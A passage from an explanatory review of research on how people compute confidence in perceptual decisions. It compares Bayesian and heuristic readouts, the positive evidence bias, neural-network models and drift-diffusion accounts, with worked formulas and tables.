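| 2: groups spread in two dimensions | 541 (371 to 735) | 1,631 (1,179 to 2,159) |
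| 3: groups in a row, with feedback | 100 (46 to 156) | 1,113 (817 to 1,447) |

Per trial, the Difference model assigned people's responses about 5% more probability than the Max model did in the first two experiments and 1% more in the third. The third experiment had more black dots at the far left and right, where every model predicts high confidence. When Li and Ma simulated observers in all three experiments, this alone brought the models closer together in the third. The smaller lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that feedback had taught people to report their probability of being right.

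The third experiment also addresses an objection to the first two, that no answer was objectively correct because the computer placed the black dot without first assigning it to a group. In the third, the computer picked a group and drew the dot's position from that group's distribution, so people could report a real probability of being correct. The Difference model still fit the data best.

These results count against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, because two trials with the same posterior for the chosen option could get different ratings. They are still compatible with Bayesian inference at the earlier step, since the best-fitting model applies Bayes' rule to all three groups. Li and Ma also tested heuristics that use the black dot's position and the group centres but no posterior. None fitted better than the Difference model, although one matched it in the second experiment. In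 Adler and Ma's experiments, by contrast, simple rules fitted better than the Bayesian models. Li and Ma suggest that differences between the tasks may explain this, because Adler and Ma's participants had to remember the categories and keep track of changing sensory noise.

Li and Ma offer two reasons why people might use the lead. One is that people may know their own posteriors contain errors. If the top two options have posteriors of 0.50 and 0.45, a small error could have reversed their order, so the chance of having missed the best option is high. Confidence would then be the probability of having made the best available choice, rather than the probability that the choice is correct, and it could be high even when the choice is probably wrong.

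Alternatively, people may discard the least likely option and apply Bayes' rule correctly to the simplified, two-choice problem. Their confidence would then be the top posterior divided by the sum of the top two, which is 0.53 for the first set in the earlier table and 0.62 for the second. Li and Ma could not distinguish this ratio rule from the Difference model in the first two experiments, and in the third the ratio rule was behind by only 51 points (18 to 90).

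### Adding an option nobody would choose

A different readout performed best when researchers varied the number of options. In *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions*, Comay, Della Bella and colleagues (2023) tested whether an obviously wrong third option affects confidence. In their first experiment, 99 people (after exclusions) saw two or three shapes for a second, picked the largest, and rated from 0% to 100% how sure they were of being correct. The third shape was so small that people chose it on only 7 of 11,751 trials.

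Under both the Max and the Difference models, an option with a posterior near zero should not affect confidence, because it changes neither the top posterior nor its lead over the second. But for 72 of the 99 people, confidence rose when the small third shape was present. The shape did not make the task easier, since response times stayed the same and accuracy fell slightly at one level of difficulty.

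Comay and colleagues explained this with an "average-residual" readout, which subtracts the average posterior of all the unchosen options from that of the chosen one. A hopeless option lowers that average. The posteriors of the unchosen options add up to 1 − p, so with n options the readout is

confidence = p − (1 − p)/(n − 1) = (np − 1)/(n − 1)

Going from two options to three without changing p therefore adds (1 − p)/2. The increase is 0.20 when p is 0.6 but only 0.025 when p is 0.95, which matches the finding that the third shape mattered more on hard trials. The researchers also tested a readout that adds up the chosen option's lead over every other option. Adding an option with no chance of being correct raises this readout by p, so the third option's effect would not shrink on easy trials. This readout fitted the data worst.

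The formula also shows that this result and Li and Ma's are about different things. When the number of options is fixed, the average-residual value always rises with p. As Li and Ma point out, this makes it functionally equivalent to the Max model, so their data count against both. The average-residual readout can outperform the Max model only when the number of options varies. Its value is zero when p equals chance (1/n) and one when p is 1, so people could produce these ratings by judging how far their probability of being correct is above chance. That would still violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, under which a probability of 0.6 should get the same rating whether there are two options or three.

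The evidence for this readout is fairly weak. Its log likelihood was 23 points better than the Difference model's and 32 better than the Max model's, giving it total AIC leads of 46 and 64 across 99 people. In a second experiment, 18 people saw up to three hopeless shapes. Confidence was again higher when any hopeless shapes were present, but the researchers found no evidence that adding more raised it further. The formula predicts diminishing increases (for p = 0.7, the value goes from 0.40 with two options to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.63 with three, four and five), so 18 people may have been too few to detect them.

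One result from a version of Li and Ma's task is harder to explain. When Comay and colleagues placed a third cluster of dots far from the target, the confidence of 52 people did not change. Viewing time does not explain why a third shape affected confidence but a third cluster did not, because the difference remained when the shapes stayed on the screen until people answered and when the clusters disappeared after a second. People took longer to respond when the third cluster was present, which may mean that they were less certain and that this cancelled the effect. The small shapes might also have made the largest one look bigger, an illusion that the clusters would not produce. Comay and colleagues doubt this, because the illusion should have mattered most on easy trials and with the smallest third shapes, and it did not.

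*Confidence increases with number of alternatives in a digit categorization task* (Zheng, Haddara and Rahnev, 2025) also finds that confidence rises with the number of options, even when performance is matched. Either the average-residual readout or the lead over the runner-up could explain this. The lead can grow because the remaining probability is divided among more rivals. If p is 0.7, the lead is 0.4 with two options, and 0.6 with four if the three rivals are equally likely.

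Confidence can also rise without any change in the readout. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev describes an experiment by Baldassi and colleagues in which people judged the tilt of one patch among up to 15 upright ones. More upright patches led to more errors and higher confidence in those errors. With more patches, noise is more likely to make one of them look strongly tilted.

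### Eight digits and a neural network

The readouts compared so far all start from posteriors, but people may not be able to compute posteriors when there are many possible answers. Rahnev's *Confidence in the Real World* gives the example of naming the country whose capital is Santiago. Most people could not list all the candidates, so they could not divide the probability among them. Posteriors also discard some information that seems relevant to confidence. Doubling the support for every option leaves the posteriors unchanged, so someone torn between two strong candidates can have the same posteriors as someone with no idea.

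Shekhar and colleagues included readouts of raw evidence in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*. Sixty people saw noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 for 0.3 seconds each, named them and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. To estimate the evidence behind each answer, the researchers used RTNet, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its connection strengths vary randomly, so its response to the same image differs slightly each time. It adds up these responses until the total for one digit reaches a threshold. The eight digits' totals are the raw evidence.

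To compute posteriors, the researchers used 9,520 other images to estimate how the eight totals are distributed for each digit, then applied Bayes' rule. They compared seven readouts, including a "softmax" rule, which rescales the raw totals to add up to 1 and takes the largest. The raw difference between the top two totals fitted best. The table shows how much better it fitted than the others, in AIC per person.

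| Readout | Starts from | Lead of the raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average-residual | Posteriors | 11.6 (4.3 to 18.2) |
| Difference between the top two | Posteriors | 15.7 (7.6 to 24.2) |
| Entropy | Posteriors | 22.4 (11.7 to 36.0) |
| Chosen option only | Raw evidence | 58.7 (46.7 to 76.7) |
| Softmax | Raw evidence | 69.8 (51.3 to 103.3) |
| Chosen option only (Bayesian confidence hypothesis) | Posteriors | 80.6 (60.6 to 108.8) |

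The last row makes the evidence against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis look stronger than it is. There were always eight options, so the average-residual value is (8p − 1)/7, which always rises with p. With free criteria, it should fit exactly as well as p itself, yet the two scores differ by 69 points. Since the two theories make identical predictions here, the gap must come from how the researchers calculated or fitted the values. Using the better score for both is fairer and cuts the raw difference's lead over the Bayesian readout from 81 points to about 12, or from about 4% to 0.6% per trial.

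The readouts also differed in which features of the ratings they predicted well. The table shows the squared error for four of these features, where lower is better.

| Feature of the ratings | Raw difference | Posterior difference | Average-residual | Posterior of chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy against difficult images | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.077 |
| Instructions to be fast or accurate | 0.155 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.142 |
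| Folded X | 0.245 | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.308 |
| Average confidence for each digit | 1.391 | 2.035 | 2.100 | 2.231 |

The first three readouts did not differ significantly on difficulty or the folded X. The average-residual readout predicted the effect of instructions significantly better than the raw difference did, although every readout wrongly predicted higher confidence when people aimed for accuracy. The raw difference was clearly better only at predicting how confidence varied from digit to digit, which depends on the digits the network easily confuses.

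All these results rely on RTNet's evidence resembling people's. Shekhar and colleagues could not fit the network to individuals, so they matched its accuracy to the group average and fitted only three criteria to each person. RTNet is also more consistent than people when shown the same image again. When the researchers tried four of the readouts in three other networks, the fits were 430 to more than 3,500 AIC points per person worse than that of the best readout with RTNet. They attribute the poorer fits to the other networks' failure to match people's choices. The choice of network therefore affects the fit much more than the choice of readout, and a network closer to human vision could change the ranking of the top few readouts. Posterior readouts also depend on an estimate of the distribution of the network's evidence for each digit, and errors in that estimate would worsen their fit.

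### More dots in the same proportions

A simpler task allows a more direct test because it does not need a neural network. In *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) showed people a cloud of red, green and blue dots for half a second and asked them to judge which colour had the most dots. The researchers assumed that n dots produce evidence with a mean of n and noise proportional to n. A model with a single noise parameter reproduced the main patterns of accuracy across up to 12 combinations of dots.

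If noise grows in proportion to the number of dots, 100, 75 and 40 dots are as hard to tell apart as 80, 60 and 32. The posteriors should then be the same, and so should any readout of them. But the raw difference between the top two colours falls from an average of about 25 to about 20. In the experiment with these displays, 25 people gave confidence ratings 0.19 points higher, on a four-point scale, when there were more dots. The raw-difference model predicted an increase of 0.20, and the Bayesian model predicted zero. In a second experiment with 15 people, ratings were 0.15 points higher, while the raw-difference model predicted 0.13 and the Bayesian model 0.01.

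When the researchers redistributed dots between the two less common colours, the Bayesian readout predicted the change in confidence better than the raw difference did in three of four comparisons. In one, people were more accurate with 98, 72 and 72 dots than with 98, 84 and 48, but their confidence was 0.16 points lower. The Bayesian readout predicted a drop of 0.19, and the raw difference predicted a drop of only 0.05. Overall, the raw difference still had the better AIC, by 124 points in the first experiment and 185 in the second, or about 0.4% per trial in both. The Bayesian readout fitted better for 12 of the 40 people.

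In *Probability versus Evidence*, Xue and colleagues extended the test to three to five clouds of dots and added the posterior difference and entropy as candidate readouts. The raw difference fit better than the next-best readout by 61, 303 and 2,110 AIC points in three experiments. None of the readouts based on posteriors reproduced the rise in confidence as the number of dots increased.

That failure rules out more than Li and Ma's result does, because changing the readout cannot fix it as long as the posteriors stay the same. Wrong beliefs about noise could still explain it. An observer who assumed the same amount of noise in every display would treat a lead of 25 dots as stronger evidence than a lead of 20, and so would become more confident with more dots while still applying Bayes' rule. To test this, researchers would have to fit a Bayesian model with that belief and check whether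 it also predicts what happens when dots move between the two less common colours.

Any readout that uses the runner-up requires people to keep some evidence about options they did not choose. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) tested this in *Decisions Are Based on Less Information Than Metacognitive Judgments in Multialternative Contexts*. Eighteen people looked for the largest of four shapes, and another 18 for the largest of 12. After an error, they guessed again without seeing the shapes again. These second guesses were right 54% of the time with four shapes, where chance was 33%, and 20% of the time with 12, where chance was 9%. People's confidence in them distinguished right from wrong better than chance. The model fitted better when extra noise affected the evidence used for the second guess but not for confidence. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that people may know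 more about the rejected options when they rate a guess than when they make it.

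## Confidence that counts only the evidence for the chosen option

In tasks with several options, people's confidence seems to depend on how strong the second-best option is. Yet several studies of two-choice tasks have found that confidence depends mostly on the evidence for the chosen option and little on the evidence for the rejected one, even though people weigh both fully when they choose. Researchers call this the positive evidence bias.

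Suppose each option produces its own signal, with noise of 1. The signal averages 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other. For a Bayesian observer who knows this, the log odds that the choice is correct are the chosen signal minus the other one. This subtraction is the balance-of-evidence rule. Signals of 2 and 1 therefore give a posterior of 0.73, and so do signals of 3 and 2. The chosen-evidence rule, which Aitchison and colleagues tested as their Max model, uses only the chosen signal. An observer who follows it is more confident in the second case, although the choice is no more likely to be right.

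### Same accuracy, more confidence

Researchers test for the bias by strengthening the evidence for both options together, so that accuracy stays the same, and checking whether confidence rises. They can superimpose two stimuli, raise the contrast of both and ask which is stronger, or strengthen a single stimulus along with the visual noise that hides it.

Samaha and Denison (2022), in *The positive evidence bias in perceptual confidence is unlikely post-decisional*, used the method with noise. They analysed data from 23 people, who judged whether a striped patch was tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The noise had a contrast of 50% or 100%. For each person and noise level, they found the patch contrast that gave about 75% correct answers. Doubling the noise contrast roughly doubled the patch contrast people needed.

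People reported the tilt and their confidence, high or low, with one key press. They were right about equally often with the weaker images (79% of trials) and the stronger ones (78%), but they reported high confidence more often with the stronger ones (56% versus 53%, p = 0.034). This bias appeared both when the image lasted 50 milliseconds and when it stayed until people answered, so it is not a distortion of memory. Because people reported their choice and confidence together, they are also unlikely to have gathered extra evidence after choosing.

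The effect is small, with the criterion for high confidence falling from 0.87 to 0.79 in units of noise. If the stronger images doubled both the signal and the noise inside the observer, someone who kept the same raw criterion would have halved it in these units, to about 0.44. On that assumption, people adjusted for most of the change. This version of the experiment also can't show that people ignore the evidence against their choice, because someone who subtracted one signal from the other but adjusted too little for the noise would show the same bias.

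### Chance fluctuations in motion and brightness

An early study, *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman, 2012), did address the two kinds of evidence separately. Nineteen people watched moving dots for 0.7 seconds, looked up or down to report the direction, and marked their confidence on a continuous scale. Because the dots moved partly at random, some trials happened to contain a little more upward or downward motion than others. The researchers measured these deviations and compared them between trials with high and low confidence.

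More motion in the chosen direction and less motion in the other direction affected choices about equally. Confidence depended more on the chosen direction, and the researchers described it as "virtually blind" to evidence for the other one. But the statistical support is thin, because the test comparing the two influences gave a t value of 1.84 with 18 degrees of freedom, which is significant at the usual 5% level only if the test is one-tailed.

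The evidence for the two directions was also not independent, because the number of dots was fixed. Another experiment avoided this problem by varying the brightness of two flickering patches separately every 40 milliseconds. Participants judged which patch was brighter, and their confidence again depended mainly on the brightness of the patch they chose. This result was significant in a two-tailed test, but only five people took part.

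### When better performance makes confidence less informative

*Heuristic use of perceptual evidence leads to dissociation* (Maniscalco, Peters and Lau, 2016) derives a prediction from the chosen-evidence rule. Suppose a target appears on the left or right, and the observer picks the side with the stronger signal. Targets on the left always have a strength of 1, while those on the right vary in strength. The table shows the average value of each confidence rule when the observer answers "left", calculated with noise of 1 in both signals.

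| Strength of right target | Chosen evidence, correct | Chosen evidence, errors | Balance, correct | Balance, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.73 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 0.73 |

When the right target is strong, the observer answers "left" by mistake only if noise makes the left signal stronger than the right one. If the observer's confidence depends only on the left signal, it is almost as high for these errors as for correct "left" answers. So as the right target gets stronger, accuracy improves, but confidence becomes less informative for "left" answers and more informative for "right" answers. Under the balance rule, the confidence gap between correct answers and errors widens for "left" answers too.

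In the experiment, people saw two patches of noise for 33 milliseconds, reported which one contained stripes and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One target had a fixed strength, while the other had five possible strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the fixed one. The analysis included only four people, but each did 4,000 trials. They showed the predicted crossover. As performance improved, confidence separated right from wrong answers better for one side and worse for the other. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple balance rule.

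Four other people then staked one to four points on each answer and got feedback every time. Some still showed the crossover, while others improved, so Maniscalco and colleagues suspected that it came from habit rather than a fixed limit of the brain. The experimenters mistakenly told people to match their stakes to their chance of being right, but they would have won the most points by staking all four whenever that chance was above one half. People used the whole scale anyway, and their stakes were more informative than the ratings in the first experiment.

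Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) later reproduced the crossover with a model of neurons that inhibit one another to different degrees (*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*). In this model, confidence depends most on the neurons least inhibited by evidence for the other option.

### Recordings from inside the brain

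People might neglect the evidence against their choice because the brain no longer has it. Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, tested this in six epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients judged whether a degraded image showed a face or a house, with 81% accuracy, and reported high or low confidence with the same button press.

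The researchers trained a classifier to tell faces from houses using electrical activity at 80–120 hertz. From its weights, they calculated how much evidence each trial's recordings contained for a face and for a house. The difference between the two predicted the patients' choices better than either alone. The evidence for the chosen category alone predicted their confidence about as well as the difference did (p = 0.53).

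A failure to find an improvement is weak evidence, because the recordings might have been too noisy to show one. Peters and colleagues estimated this noise from how well they could predict the patients' choices. The same signal predicted accuracy as well as the noise allowed, but it predicted confidence less well than it should have if patients had used all the evidence behind their choices. A direct comparison favoured the chosen-evidence rule over the balance rule with a probability of 72.8% (chance was 50%), or odds of only about 2.7 to 1.

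In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) applied a similar analysis to an artificial neural network whose choices and confidence both came from a single internal variable. Their classifier produced the same apparent split between choices and confidence when it used all 11,236 units, but when it used only the last layer before the outputs, the balance of evidence predicted both better. Recordings from widely spread electrodes could mislead in the same way, so the patients' data do not establish that the brain discards evidence when it computes confidence.

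### Limits of the chosen-evidence rule

Most support for the chosen-evidence rule comes from comparing it only with the balance rule. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* points out that these comparisons assumed that changing a stimulus leaves the noise unchanged. When more models are compared, the chosen-evidence rule has usually done worse than models that add noise to the confidence rating or let confidence rise with the visibility of the stimulus. So the bias can be real even if people do not follow this rule.

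Adler and Ma observed that the ratings in their Task B do not fit a positive-evidence rule either. In that task, tilts in both categories centred on horizontal, and category 2 had the wider spread. If the evidence for a category is its likelihood, the evidence for category 2 is greatest at horizontal and falls as the tilt gets steeper. Without noise, that likelihood is 31% lower at 12 degrees than at 6. But the likelihood of category 1 falls much faster, so the posterior for category 2 rises from 0.62 to above 0.99. Someone who counted only the likelihood of the chosen category would therefore be less confident in category 2 at 12 degrees than at 6, even though it is more probable at 12.

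### Why an ideal observer might weigh evidence unevenly

The balance rule is right only under particular assumptions about the signals. The chosen-evidence rule can separate correct answers from errors better than the balance rule when the signal for the option present varies more than the signal for the absent one, as Miyoshi and Lau showed in *A decision-congruent heuristic gives superior metacognitive sensitivity under realistic variance assumptions* (2020).

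The reason follows from Bayes' rule. Let the signal for the present option have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and the other signal a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log odds that the choice is correct are

log odds = g(x_chosen) − g(x_other), where g(x) = ½(1 − 1/τ²)x² + (μ/τ²)x

If τ is 1, the squared term disappears and only the difference between the signals matters. If τ is larger, g gets steeper as the signal grows, so a small change in a strong signal matters more than the same change in a weak one. With μ and τ both equal to 2 and signals of 3 and 1, the chosen signal has 2.2 times the weight of the other. The chosen-evidence rule is still an approximation, but it can be better than simple subtraction.

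Targets that vary in contrast can have a similar effect. The Bayesian observer in the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues took strong signals as a sign of a high-contrast target. It would show a positive evidence bias even though it had only two answers to consider and used all the evidence.

Webb and colleagues asked whether the bias would emerge in a system that learned to predict its own accuracy from images. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits or everyday objects, with an extra output that learned to predict whether each answer was correct. They used rewards to train other networks to judge whether stripes tilted left or right, and these networks could opt out for a small, certain reward. Contrast and noise both varied during training.

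All three kinds of network acquired the bias. At equal accuracy, their confidence was higher, or they opted out less often, when signal and noise were both strong. The bias also appeared when the researchers superimposed two stimuli and raised the contrast of both. A version trained on pairs of digits reproduced the crossover found by Maniscalco and colleagues.

The networks could have learned a crude rule, so Webb and colleagues compared them with an ideal observer. They trained a separate network to compress each training image into two numbers. In this compressed space, the images of each category spread about 2.4 times as far in one direction as in the other, and the long directions for the two categories were 51 degrees apart. An observer that applied Bayes' rule to these distributions showed the same bias as the networks. Across many combinations of contrasts for two superimposed digits,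 this observer explained 89% of the variation in the networks' confidence, compared with 82% for the chosen-evidence rule and 42% for the balance rule.

Changing the training images changed the bias, as the table shows.

| What varied during training | Bias after training |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | Confidence 0.05 higher for strong signal and noise |
| Contrast only | Confidence 0.27 higher |
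| Noise only | Reversed |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | None |

When only contrast varies, the network learns to rely on it because it is a good guide to whether an answer is right. Low noise is the better guide when only noise varies. Networks generally distinguished their correct answers from their errors best under the conditions in which they had trained. This suggests that the bias comes from inference that works well in its usual setting but that experiments test in a different one. The results are strong evidence that optimisation can produce the bias, but weaker evidence about people, because nobody knows which mixture of contrast and noise their visual systems have adapted to.

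### Ten hypotheses and two answers

Peters and colleagues had suggested that the bias suits everyday perception, where people must work out whether anything is there and what it is. There are seldom just two possibilities outside the laboratory. In *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) turned Peters and colleagues' suggestion into an exact Bayesian model.

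Their observer considers k possible stimuli, although the task allows only two answers. Each stimulus has its own signal with noise of 1, which averages μ if that stimulus is present and 0 otherwise. All k are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

p(chosen | signals) = exp(μ x_chosen) / Σ exp(μ x_j)

where the sum runs over all k stimuli. The observer gives whichever of the two permitted answers has the higher posterior and reports that posterior as confidence. The log odds are

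log odds = μ x_chosen − log Σ exp(μ x_j)

where the sum now leaves out the chosen stimulus. Raising the chosen signal by a small amount raises the log odds by μ times that amount. Raising the signal for the other answer lowers them by less, because that answer is only one of the k − 1 alternatives in the sum. Its effect is μ multiplied by its share of the probability that remains once the chosen stimulus is set aside.

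The chosen signal therefore outweighs the other answer's signal by a factor of

ratio = 1 + Σ exp[ μ(x_j − x_other) ]

where the sum runs over the k − 2 stimuli that are not permitted answers. When all the signals are equal, each term in the sum is 1, so the ratio is k − 1. The table shows this ratio and the posteriors for two pairs of signals, with μ at 1 and all the remaining signals at 0.

| Hypotheses k | Ratio, all signals equal | Confidence, signals 2 and 1 | Confidence, signals 3 and 2 |
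|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Raising both signals leaves confidence unchanged when there are two hypotheses, but increases it from 0.41 to 0.57 when there are ten. The choice is the same in every row because it depends only on which of the two permitted answers has the stronger signal, so accuracy stays at 76% whatever k is. The observer shows a positive evidence bias even though it applies Bayes' rule without error.

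However, Kozyra and colleagues found that confidence separates correct answers from errors less well as k increases. The observer with ten hypotheses is also underconfident if one of the two answers must be right. With signals of 2 and 1, the chosen answer would be correct 73% of the time, but the observer gives it a probability of only 41%. This error would not be visible on a rating scale from "low" to "high", but it could be on a scale in percentages.

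To see whether trained networks behave similarly, the researchers trained networks of Webb and colleagues' design on between two and ten different digits. They adjusted the images so that the networks were right 55% of the time, whether signal and noise were both weak or both strong. The networks were more confident when both were strong, and the difference grew with the number of digits (p = 0.005).

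An accuracy of 55% is close to chance with two digits but far above it with ten, which might have distorted the comparison. Kozyra and colleagues therefore repeated it at accuracies of 65% and 75%, and again with each network's accuracy halfway between chance and 100%. The bias grew with the number of digits every time.

However, the networks do not follow the formula closely. The formula predicts no bias with two hypotheses, but networks whose output layers had learned only two digits were still more confident about the strong images (0.72 against 0.70). The extra digits that some of these networks had learned in their earlier layers (up to ten in total) do not explain the bias, because it shrank slightly as those layers learned more. Webb and colleagues' networks for judging left or right tilt also showed the bias with just two categories. Having more digits to choose from therefore seems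 to enlarge a bias that has another source, probably the variation in contrast and noise during training.

### Can the number of hypotheses be tested?

The formula can match almost any degree of preference for the chosen evidence. If the chosen signal counts four times as much, the observer must have five hypotheses in mind, and if it counts nine times as much, ten. Nobody has measured how many hypotheses people consider in these tasks, so k can be set to whatever value fits the data. This exposes the formula to the general criticism that Bayesian models can be adjusted to fit any result.

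When people have to pick the stronger signal, the account can never give the rejected signal more weight than the chosen one. It also predicts that a rejected signal counts for more when it stands out from the remaining alternatives. With ten hypotheses, the chosen signal has 3.9 times the weight of the rejected one when the signals are 2 and 1, but 2.1 times when they are 3 and 2. Someone who follows the chosen-evidence rule, by contrast, ignores the rejected signal however strong it is.

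A further problem is that people in these experiments know that only two answers are possible. Kozyra and colleagues assume that all k stimuli are equally likely beforehand. If they are not, the ratio for equal signals becomes

ratio = (1 − prior of chosen stimulus) / prior of other answer

If someone gives a combined prior of 5% to everything except the two permitted answers and divides the rest equally between them, the ratio is about 1.1, however many other stimuli there are. For the ratio to reach 9, the person must give 80% of the prior to stimuli that the experiment never shows. A Bayesian observer who believed the instructions would give those stimuli a prior of zero, and the bias would vanish. So the account works only if people disbelieve the instructions, cannot use them in perception, or rate how sure they are of what they saw instead of how likely their answer is to be right.

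The hypothesis space also explains the bias better for superimposed stimuli than for images in which signal and noise get stronger together. Posteriors depend only on differences between signals, so raising all k signals equally has no effect. Visual noise contains patterns at every tilt, so stronger noise probably strengthens the other alternatives along with the two answers.

*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues, 2020) reports a finding in its favour. A larger total number of dots raised people's confidence when they chose the display with the most dots, but lowered it when they chose the display with the fewest. An observer with more than two hypotheses should show this reversal, because confidence in having picked the weakest option is one minus that option's posterior, and this confidence falls when the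 signals for both answers rise. Kozyra and colleagues note that a fixed asymmetry in sensory noise could not easily explain such a quick change. But someone who looked only at the chosen display, and treated a low number as good evidence when asked for the fewest, would also show the reversal.

Other results are hard for several Bayesian accounts to explain. Mazor, Charles and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, tested four models in which confidence is a Bayesian estimate based on the same evidence as the choice. Two of them produced a positive evidence bias when the task was to tell stimuli apart, with no heuristic built in. But none explained a result from the task in which people judged whether a bright stimulus was present. People were more confident that it was present when one of the stimuli on the screen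 was unusually dark.

Kozyra and colleagues propose changing how many stimuli people expect while keeping the actual stimuli the same. The experimenter could go further and control the priors. People would see two superimposed digits of different contrast and choose which of two named digits was stronger. On some trials, a third digit would be the strongest, so neither answer would be right. The ratio for equal signals should be 1.5 if this happened on 20% of trials, and 9 if it happened on 80%, with eight other digits equally likely. The ratio should be 1 if it never happened and people believed that.

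The trials used to measure the bias would be identical in all three conditions. An observer who infers over a wider set of hypotheses should change the weights as soon as the priors change, and by roughly the predicted amounts. An observer who follows the chosen-evidence rule should not change them at all. An observer whose bias comes from long experience of varying contrast should not change them either, but that bias should shrink or reverse after enough practice with images in which only the noise varies. The experimenter would have to announce the priors and withhold feedback, because people could otherwise learn the new weights by trial and error.

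## Evidence that arrives over time

In the models so far, all the evidence on a trial arrives at once. But many decisions take time because the stimulus, such as a cloud of moving dots, gives only a little information at each moment. Confidence may then depend on both how much evidence the observer gathered and how long it took to gather.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard model of such decisions is the drift-diffusion model. The observer keeps a running total, x, of the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other. The total starts at zero. As *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* sets out, it changes in each short interval τ by

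change in x = vτ + √τ × (a random number from the standard bell curve)

where the noise is set to 1. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up. It is positive if the first option is correct and negative if the second is, and it is further from zero when the stimulus is easier. The observer chooses the first option when x reaches an upper threshold, +a, and the second when it reaches −a. Higher thresholds make decisions slower and more accurate.

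The model explains choices and response times well but has trouble with confidence. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* that the total is always the same size when the observer decides. An observer who based confidence on that total would therefore be equally confident on every trial. But people's confidence varies, and within a task they usually give lower ratings to slower decisions.

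What a Bayesian observer should do depends on whether difficulty varies. Suppose that it does not, so the drift rate is always either +m or −m. After time t, the total has a mean of mt or −mt and a variance of t. With equal priors,

log odds = [ (x + mt)² − (x − mt)² ] / 2t = 2mx

Time cancels out, so the total is all the observer needs.

Now suppose that the drift rate varies across trials, following a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of η. Its sign determines the right answer and its size the difficulty. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the drift rate is another bell curve, with a mean of x/(t + 1/η²) and a variance of 1/(t + 1/η²). The probability that the drift rate has the same sign as x is then

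confidence = Φ( |x| / √(t + 1/η²) )

The table gives this probability for η = 1.

| Total evidence x | t = 1 | t = 3 | t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The same total evidence justifies less confidence when it took longer to gather, because slow accumulation suggests a hard trial, on which noise could easily have produced the total. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, note that the total and the elapsed time contain all the relevant information, even if the decision thresholds change during the trial. The observer therefore does not need to remember how the total rose and fell.

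If the thresholds are fixed and confidence uses no later evidence, the total x is the same at every decision, so Bayesian confidence depends only on time. Any rule that gives lower ratings to slower decisions can then match it exactly if the rule's criteria are free to vary. To distinguish such rules from Bayesian inference, experimenters need trials with different totals but the same decision time.

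### Subtracting a penalty for time

A simple rule can come close to the Bayesian answer even when both the total evidence x and the time t vary. For example, an observer could subtract 0.3 from x for each unit of time and report high confidence if the result exceeds 1.1. A Bayesian observer might report high confidence when the posterior exceeds 0.84, which for η = 1 means x exceeds √(t + 1).

| Time t | Total needed, Bayesian | Total needed, simple rule | Posterior at the rule's cut-off |
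|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.88 |
| 24 | 5.00 | 8.30 | 0.95 |

The cut-offs are almost identical between t = 1 and t = 3, much as a straight line could approximate the Bayesian boundary in the tilt task. The rule needs no prior, likelihood or posterior.

The same penalty also works fairly well for other ratings. If a cut-off matches a posterior of 0.69 at t = 2, the posterior at that cut-off is 0.66 at t = 1 and 0.72 at t = 3. A Bayesian observer would keep it at 0.69 at all three times. The rule fails when decisions take very long. With a threshold of 2, the penalty exceeds the evidence after about 6.7 units of time, and the resulting confidence implies that the observer chose an option they believed to be wrong. Calder-Travis and colleagues note that a subtractive rule would need a limit on the penalty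 to avoid this.

Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, propose a rule that works over a wider range:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp[ −(α|x| + β)/√t ])

Here α is the weight on the evidence and β is a general bias towards high or low confidence. They argue that nobody could learn the chance of being right separately for every combination of evidence and time, but that people could learn α and β. In a million simulated trials, the rule's output correlated at 0.99 with the true posterior.

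In two experiments with people, the rule also fitted confidence ratings better than the exact posterior did, by more than 100 points per person on BIC, a score similar to AIC. Much of this advantage may come from α and β, which let the rule describe people who are generally overconfident or underconfident. The exact posterior could not be adjusted in this way, so the result is not strong evidence that people use this approximation.

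Le Denmat and colleagues also used their rule, with altered values of α or β, to generate feedback for people. When the feedback stopped, people's confidence had shifted in the expected direction, but their speed and accuracy had not changed. In a further experiment, feedback with an altered β also shifted confidence in a different task. People can therefore learn a new way of turning evidence into confidence that is not tied to particular stimuli.

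### Monkeys offered a safe option

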